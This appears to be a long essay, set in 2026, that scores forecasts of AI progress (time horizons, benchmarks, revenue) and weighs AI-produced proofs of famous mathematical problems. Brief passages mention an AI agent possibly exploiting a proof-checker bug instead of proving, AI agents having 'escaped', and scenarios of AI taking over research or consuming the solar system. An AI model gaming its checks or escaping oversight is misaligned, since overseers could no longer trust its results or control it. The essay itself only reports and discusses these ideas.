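The method treats capability as a single number, though Ho and colleagues say it is not really one. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. But the index predicts METR's results fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. Both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check, so their agreement does not show that either captures work in general.

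### The pace since 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score rose by 90%. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons rose by 40% that October. Epoch AI then fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

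The estimated pace depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the full record stayed at about 196 days. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months.

A small difference in doubling time becomes a large difference in horizon within two years. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and November 2026 was 20 months later. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have doubled 2.9 times, to about 7 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have doubled 5.6 times, to about 47 hours. METR's figure for the best public models in November was 27 hours, or 4.8 doublings, which implies one doubling every 4.2 months.

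The doubling time of 4.2 months is approximate because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on new, harder tasks. But the change of tasks would have had to distort the results a great deal to hide a return to the old doubling time of seven months. Even if the new tasks made horizons look 2.3 times too long, the true horizon would be about 12 hours and the doubling time 5.6 months.

Most explanations of the acceleration start with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) adds that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the second doubling does not make progress four times as fast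 as before.

The more alarming explanation for Anthropic's change is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI assistance and how much from reinforcement learning.

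### A sharper break in OpenAI's loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token grew by 2% a year before then and by 17% a year since.

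Scaling laws suggested the opposite. Under a power law, the loss falls by a constant percentage each year if computing power grows at a steady rate, so each year's drop should shrink as the loss does.

The break may partly reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties. As gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. By METR's two lines, that average is a fall of a little under 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

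Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how much that can matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

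The capability indexes show no break as sharp as the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers proposed an explanation in a note published on 5 December. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. For now, the loss data are a reason to expect that progress might speed up again, but only weak evidence that it already has.

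### Scoring the forecasts

Several sets of forecasts cover this period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, published her predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

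AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. It was meant as the single most likely course of events, and the median forecast behind it was later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made some of the boldest predictions among company leaders. Todd took part in LEAP and reviewed his own and others' forecasts in October 2026.

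The table covers the forecasts that can be compared most directly with results. Revenue figures are annualised.

| Forecaster | Quantity and date | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, median | RE-Bench (machine learning problems), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest, median | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest, median | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
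| AI Digest, median | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest, median | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest, median | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| AI Digest, median | Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
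| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
| LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July | Too low |
| Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours by November | Close |
| Cotra | Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 174 by November | Too low |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
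| AI 2027 | Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn | Too low |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | September 2026 at Anthropic | Too early |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| Todd | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Not yet known | Open |

*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports the score of 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best model in June, Fable 5, scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, that would have risen to about 168 by November, so the new record was around five months ahead of the trend.

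### What the forecasters got right and wrong

The AI Digest survey is the best evidence that people could foresee benchmark progress a year ahead. But its participants were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. Their good forecasts show that some people were not surprised, but are weak evidence of what most people expected.

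The survey participants' near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly due to timing. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. The organisers later updated the reference figures, so some participants answered after learning of the biggest jump of the period. Cotra had answered about a week before the announcement, and FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she did not overestimate progress.

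Participants gave different reasons for their errors. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies worked hard to do well on it. On Cybench, some assumed that the test would stay hard, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of several risks. The median participant gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI did raise that rating, so the surprisal was 1.7 bits.

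Among the questions about growth, participants' worst miss was on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result. Cotra, who came third out of the 421 overall, also badly underestimated revenue, at about $17 billion. Usefulness to paying customers grew faster than she and the median participant expected, while some benchmark scores fell short of their forecasts. People who complain about hype usually claim the opposite, that benchmark scores rise faster than usefulness.

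The LEAP panel was more cautious about capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 that gave participants a figure of 1.5 hours for the longest 80% time horizon. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year, 3.4 hours, implies a doubling time of about seven months. In effect, they extended the old trend, although the faster one had been visible for more than a year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

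The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. They gave only a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even at the old pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight hours by about September 2027. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not thought much about the two questions together. Superforecasters, who were more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, chose 2028.

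Cotra's predictions show that forecasters can overcorrect. In January, her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was already much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR estimated 27 hours using new tasks. At the current pace, that would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her January range and well below her revised guess. The change in tasks makes the comparison less clean, but so far the January forecast has done better.

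AI 2027 overestimated how fast capabilities would improve and underestimated how fast revenue would grow. One commenter in tdo's thread read its graph as putting the 80% time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. The longest that METR had measured was still only 1.5 hours the following April. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd puts the figure at 70% to 90% by mid-2026 and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. That is a reasonable verdict on a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, but being right about the pace of 2025 and 2026 does not confirm its account of what follows.

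Todd could assess five of his formal forecasts, and three of the results fell within his intervals. The other two forecasts, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and it has not.

### Straight lines on a curved scale

Todd blames his early errors partly on having treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step.

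The formula behind Epoch's index shows why that rise is large. If a score p follows a logistic curve, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount for each unit of capability. A rise from 2% to 4% increases the log-odds by 0.7, from −3.9 to −3.2. A rise from 10% to 20% increases them by about the same amount, 0.8, but a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by only 0.2.

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and gains 0.7 in log-odds each quarter. The table compares this score with a forecast that adds two percentage points each quarter.

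| Quarters since the start | Steady gain in log-odds | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 6 | 58% | 14% |

The two forecasts are almost the same for the first half-year, so a forecaster who checked the straight line after six months would have found nothing seriously wrong with it. After about five and a half quarters, the score reaches 50%, while the straight line predicts 13%.

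Near the top of a benchmark, the same arithmetic supports more cautious forecasts. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 72% after o3, and the AI Digest participants expected 88%. That would have been a gain of 1.1 in log-odds, twice what models achieved. Participants who had learned that scores rise quickly in the middle of the curve may have forgotten that they level off near the top.

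Forecasters need the rate of gain as well as the method, and that rate is hard to measure when scores are low. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* raised this problem in a comment. At the time of the LEAP question on LiveCodeBench Pro, the best models had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, a score of 7%, so solving one more would have doubled a model's score. They had solved different problems, three in total. GPT-5.2 then solved five, which raised the best score from 7% to 33% but raised the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five.

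### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, tried to make the prediction testable by counting it as failed if AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027. It put the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%.

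Redwood Research also worked out what progress to expect along the way if Anthropic's forecast was right. By September 2026, AI would usually complete Anthropic's internal engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, it would do virtually all research engineering. Redwood used a rough rule that agents can handle internal tasks about half as long as METR's horizon suggests. By that rule, the best public models in November could handle tasks of 13 or 14 hours, which is less than two working days. Anthropic has stronger unreleased models, but they would have to be very far ahead of the public ones to be on schedule.

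METR also found large gaps outside programming in its newer tests. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The prediction has been much more accurate in mathematics, where AI systems have now proved theorems that people could not.

Even so, it is too early to call the prediction false. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share grows in a straight line, it will reach about half by February 2027. If its log-odds grow steadily instead, it will be over 90%. Two data points, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, are far too few to support either projection, and leading research under human supervision is easier than replacing the researchers.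 But dismissing the prediction because 26% is far from 100% repeats the mistake of forecasters who saw 4% on a benchmark and expected years of slow progress.

Redwood Research's own trend was also too slow. It implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but METR had measured longer horizons at both success rates by November. Anthropic's forecast, which Redwood Research had contrasted with this trend, was probably too optimistic.

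Amodei's forecast about code is a milder case. In 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code by that September at the latest. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that Claude had passed that level at Anthropic a year later. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders tend to deliver on their promises up to a year late. Redwood Research also noted that AI could write nearly all of a company's code without making its engineers much more productive, so such a forecast can mean little.

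### How far to trust these results

People who worry about AI chose many of the questions. About half of the AI Digest survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, where progress was likely to be fast. Todd also chose which forecasts to review. A fair sample would include more questions about things AI has barely changed, and cautious forecasters would have done well on those.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline adds another bias. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. A review written in October will therefore find that a larger share of the forecasts it can score were too low than a review written the following January. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high, can't be scored yet.

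The institute also misreported one LEAP result at first. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. Someone nearly certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not would both answer 30%. The error does not affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores or time horizons, but it is a reason to distrust summaries of what experts believe about 2030.

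Companies also train their models on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's tasks. Naam argues that the resulting graphs are weak evidence about real work. By his reconstruction, extending METR's trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for tasks inside the company. That ratio puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

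Part of this gap comes from the reconstruction, which estimates time horizons from scores on Epoch's index. METR's own figure for public models in November was about 27 hours at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is always much shorter. But even a tenth of Naam's gap would matter to anyone planning to hand work to agents. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. This is more important than the gap itself, because a constant gap would leave the pace of progress unchanged.

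METR itself warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it used until the autumn. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because only 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours.

A reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together, so it does not change the slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would affect the slope.

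Cotra argues that time horizons may stop meaning much as they grow. A team can divide a year-long software project into pieces, but it can't divide the work of fixing a stubborn bug, because each step depends on the last. If agents can reliably do two-week pieces, they might manage much longer projects by dividing up the work. The horizon could then grow suddenly without a comparable improvement in the underlying model. She doubts this will work completely, because somebody still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

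### Who was surprised, and by what

Forecasters who extended METR's old trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, were surprised by how fast AI progressed on software tasks. By November 2026 the horizon was about four times what that trend would have given. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel were among those surprised, and they also underestimated programming scores and revenue. Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were off by decades.

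The people already most convinced that AI was advancing quickly were close on many benchmarks, but they did not expect customers to spend so much so soon, and they expected the public to worry more than it did. AI 2027 also underestimated revenue, though it overestimated capabilities. Critics could fairly say in August 2025 that its scenario was running late, but the delay turned out to be months rather than decades.

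Anyone who expected AI to leave employment and economic output largely unchanged through 2026 has not been surprised. This is compatible with the faster trend, because the forecasts that proved wrong were mostly about AI capabilities and how much AI companies earn.

Accuracy over a single year is also weak evidence of who will be right in the longer run. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

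## The mathematical results of 2026 and the dispute over what they show

Forecasters made their largest errors about AI on unsolved problems in mathematics, which is also the subject where outsiders can check AI's work most strictly. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, so nobody has to trust the company that announces the result. During 2026 AI systems solved problems that people had worked on for decades. The remaining dispute is mostly over what these results show about AI's abilities in other subjects.

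### Six months of results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, 100 points in a ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing form 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory and that outside mathematicians verified the proof.

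The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, worth $1 million each. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement accepts an answer with such a force, though Aaronson noted that the case without one was still open. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public had worked on the proof.

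On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) lists a dozen of the results, any of which could have been the result of the year in its area.

He puts a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture first. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split of a large network can take far too long, so programmers use fast methods that come close. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the standard fast method is as hard as finding a perfect answer.

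Another result is a way to multiply very large numbers that beats a barrier dating from the 1960s. The old running time was proportional to n log n, and the new one replaces log n with log n to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999. The speedup is too small to matter in practice, which shows that a major mathematical result can have no practical use.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* by comparing the primes with a lottery in which each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to one million, the lottery would produce about 78,627 primes on average. The true number is 78,498, a gap of 129. According to the hypothesis, the gap for primes up to any number N is never much larger than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when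 N is one million.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### What forecasters had expected

Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collect later forecasts.

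| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| LEAP panel | The same | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd | The same | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, just before the proof | The same | 2035 | November 2026 |
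| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 2050 | November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters, after Navier–Stokes | Another Millennium Prize problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% | November 2026 |

The researchers' forecast, made less than two years earlier, was off by 28 years. In the autumn 2023 survey, researchers had put a similar milestone 27 years away, in about 2050, so another year of progress had not brought their predicted date any closer.

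Todd's surprisal was 3.8 bits. He had underestimated progress on FrontierMath and had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Although the LEAP forecast of 60% by 2040 looks bolder, it also implied a low chance for 2026, about 6% if the chance is the same every year for 15 years.

The superforecasters' 10% is in some ways a worse error, because they gave it after AI had solved one Millennium Prize problem. The Metaculus dates are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they look, since many users don't update their forecasts often. Claude did worse than any of them. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave the Riemann proof a 0.05% chance of appearing within a 40-day window, a surprisal of 11 bits.

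Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted this correctly. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Technology executives make many predictions, so one success is weak evidence that Schmidt is generally reliable. It is stronger evidence that Marcus was overconfident, because calling a forecast "fantasy" implies that it has almost no chance of coming true.

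Some people have since overcorrected. Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders on prediction markets raised the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump to over 50% was an overreaction.

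### "Don't believe the hype"

On 2 June 2026, while these results were still coming out, 16 researchers, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which warns against hype. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and its *Signatories* page listed 4,443 names by late July. The Next Web reports that the signatories included Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

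Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the authors told governments that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. They advised governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, one of the authors, accused AI companies of using mathematics to attract investors.

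The declaration objects to companies publicising results before other mathematicians can examine them, and to people treating success on mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. It does not dispute any particular result, and it accepts that AI may have begun a significant chapter in the history of mathematics. Futurism took it as "throwing cold water on claims of a revolution in the field", which is stronger than what the text says.

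A proof that passes in Lean is correct whatever its maker's motives, so the commercial argument gives little reason to doubt the theorems. It gives more reason to doubt companies' accounts of how they found them. Lean cannot show how much people helped, how many attempts failed or what the work cost. Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the declaration, complains in Sloman's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026) that companies often keep such details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind a 2024 result in a peer-reviewed journal.

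### Proofs that nobody understands

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that Alpöge's proof was correct, and that no human could reasonably claim to understand it.

About three hours later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library answered the complaint about correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the maintainers applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, before anyone outside had seen the proof.

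- The formal statement has to mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same output.
- The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- The proof must not exploit a fault in the checking software. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

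The worry about faulty software was reasonable. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless told to, but had just written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

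Lean has also done well in practice. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check. By 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results that their makers had retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate.

The complaint about understanding still stands. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. She called its central construction "alien craziness". Many mathematicians value a proof mainly for its ideas, and nobody yet knows what ideas they can extract from 17 million lines of code.

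Anger over this and other matters had already led 25 Fields medallists to issue a declaration on 11 September, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took people decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

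Nguyen's example is good but not quite parallel, because people wrote each part of that classification. People's failure to understand the new proofs is a reason to value those proofs less, but it doesn't show that AI is less capable. People can rely on a proof they can't follow only because software such as Lean checks it, and they have no similar software for a legal strategy or a building plan.

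### Credit and cost

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a quarrel over credit. All sides agree that it built on an approach developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already using that approach on the problem, and Buckmaster's account differs substantially from OpenAI's. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Axios asks whether researchers can now safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Kai Williams describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

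Every mathematician builds on earlier work, so relying on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work does not make OpenAI's proof less of an achievement for AI. The rival team matters more, because if people were already close to a solution, AI may have brought it forward by only a short time, and the result would be weaker evidence that AI can do what people cannot.

The Riemann proof also had a human guide. In the announcement, Alpöge says he led the work to the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof mainly shows what an expert and an AI model can do together. OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because its model had very little human direction. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with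 a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile drafted a separate 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems. If someone repairs it, the claim that humans could not have proved the hypothesis in 2026 will look weaker.

The Navier–Stokes run was also expensive for a single theorem. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts it at 88 hours and $10 million or more, while Aaronson gives a cost of at least $15 million. These figures are 10 to 15 times the value of the prize, which OpenAI said it would not seek. With 10,000 agents, the run came to 880,000 agent-hours at $11 to $17 each, which is cheap for expert work.

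Cost limits who can get such results today, but it does not make the results less real. The October release suggests that a small team can now get hundreds of them without directing each one. But a single prompt can set off a lot of computing, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to the total cost.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The most important doubt is whether success in mathematics will carry over to other kinds of work. Kai Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

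The Leiden Declaration explains well why that could happen. Software can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate and mark vast numbers of problems and get almost unlimited feedback for training. No program can mark a wedding plan in the same way. The declaration calls it a "further assumption" that skill gained from proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general.

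Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, accepts much of this but is still alarmed. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet usable in a weapon but shows that the process works.

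Results on other tasks fit Yudkowsky's narrower claim better than the idea that AI is now good at everything or the idea that it is good only at mathematics. AI has improved very quickly at programming, where software can also check the work by running tests. Fable 5.2 still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which people judge, but it nearly doubled the previous best score. So AI is also getting better at tasks without an automatic check, though from a lower level. It is unclear how quickly it will keep improving at them, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence either way.

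### Did the sceptics change their standard?

Aaronson argued in September that many sceptics would not accept any evidence. In his view, computer scientists in 2006 said they would be alarmed if AI agents escaped or AI solved major mathematical problems, and both have now happened. He says many people respond that nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, then name some new feat that would really change their minds, which he calls a "shell game". He says he has simply kept the sceptical position of 2006 and applied it to the news of 2026.

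The argument works against anyone who named those signs and now denies it. It is harder to apply to sceptics in general, because Aaronson reconstructs the old standard from memory, without names, dates or documents, and hindsight bias makes such memories unreliable. Many of today's sceptics may never have agreed to that standard.

Yudkowsky's claim that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign has a similar weakness. Nick Bostrom discusses the hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Kai Williams describes the passage, an AI agent asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. This is an example of a harmless-sounding goal leading to disaster, not a prediction that disaster will be near once AI can prove the hypothesis.

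Yudkowsky has a stronger argument when he says that the Riemann hypothesis was not chosen to suit AI. A company that tries 4,000 problems and publishes only its successes will look impressive even if it fails at most of them. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics long before AI could attempt it.

Even a sceptic who agreed to the old standard may have a good reason to revise it. In 2006 it was natural to assume that a machine able to solve a Millennium Prize problem could do nearly any intellectual work. Suppose a sceptic saw a 5% chance that AI would soon reach that general level, and thought a solution 18 times as likely if AI was about to reach it as if it wasn't. The solution should then raise the 5% to about 49%. If the sceptic has since learned that automatic checking makes mathematics unusually easy to train for, the ratio might fall from 18 to two. The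 solution should then raise the 5% only to about 10%, which is a smaller change but still one the sceptic should make.

A sceptic who has learned something can say what they used to think, what changed their mind, and why that evidence would have counted even if they had liked the result. They also judge AI's failures and successes by the same standard. Someone who cited AI's mathematical mistakes as proof that it cannot reason is not entitled to call mathematics irrelevant once AI does it well.

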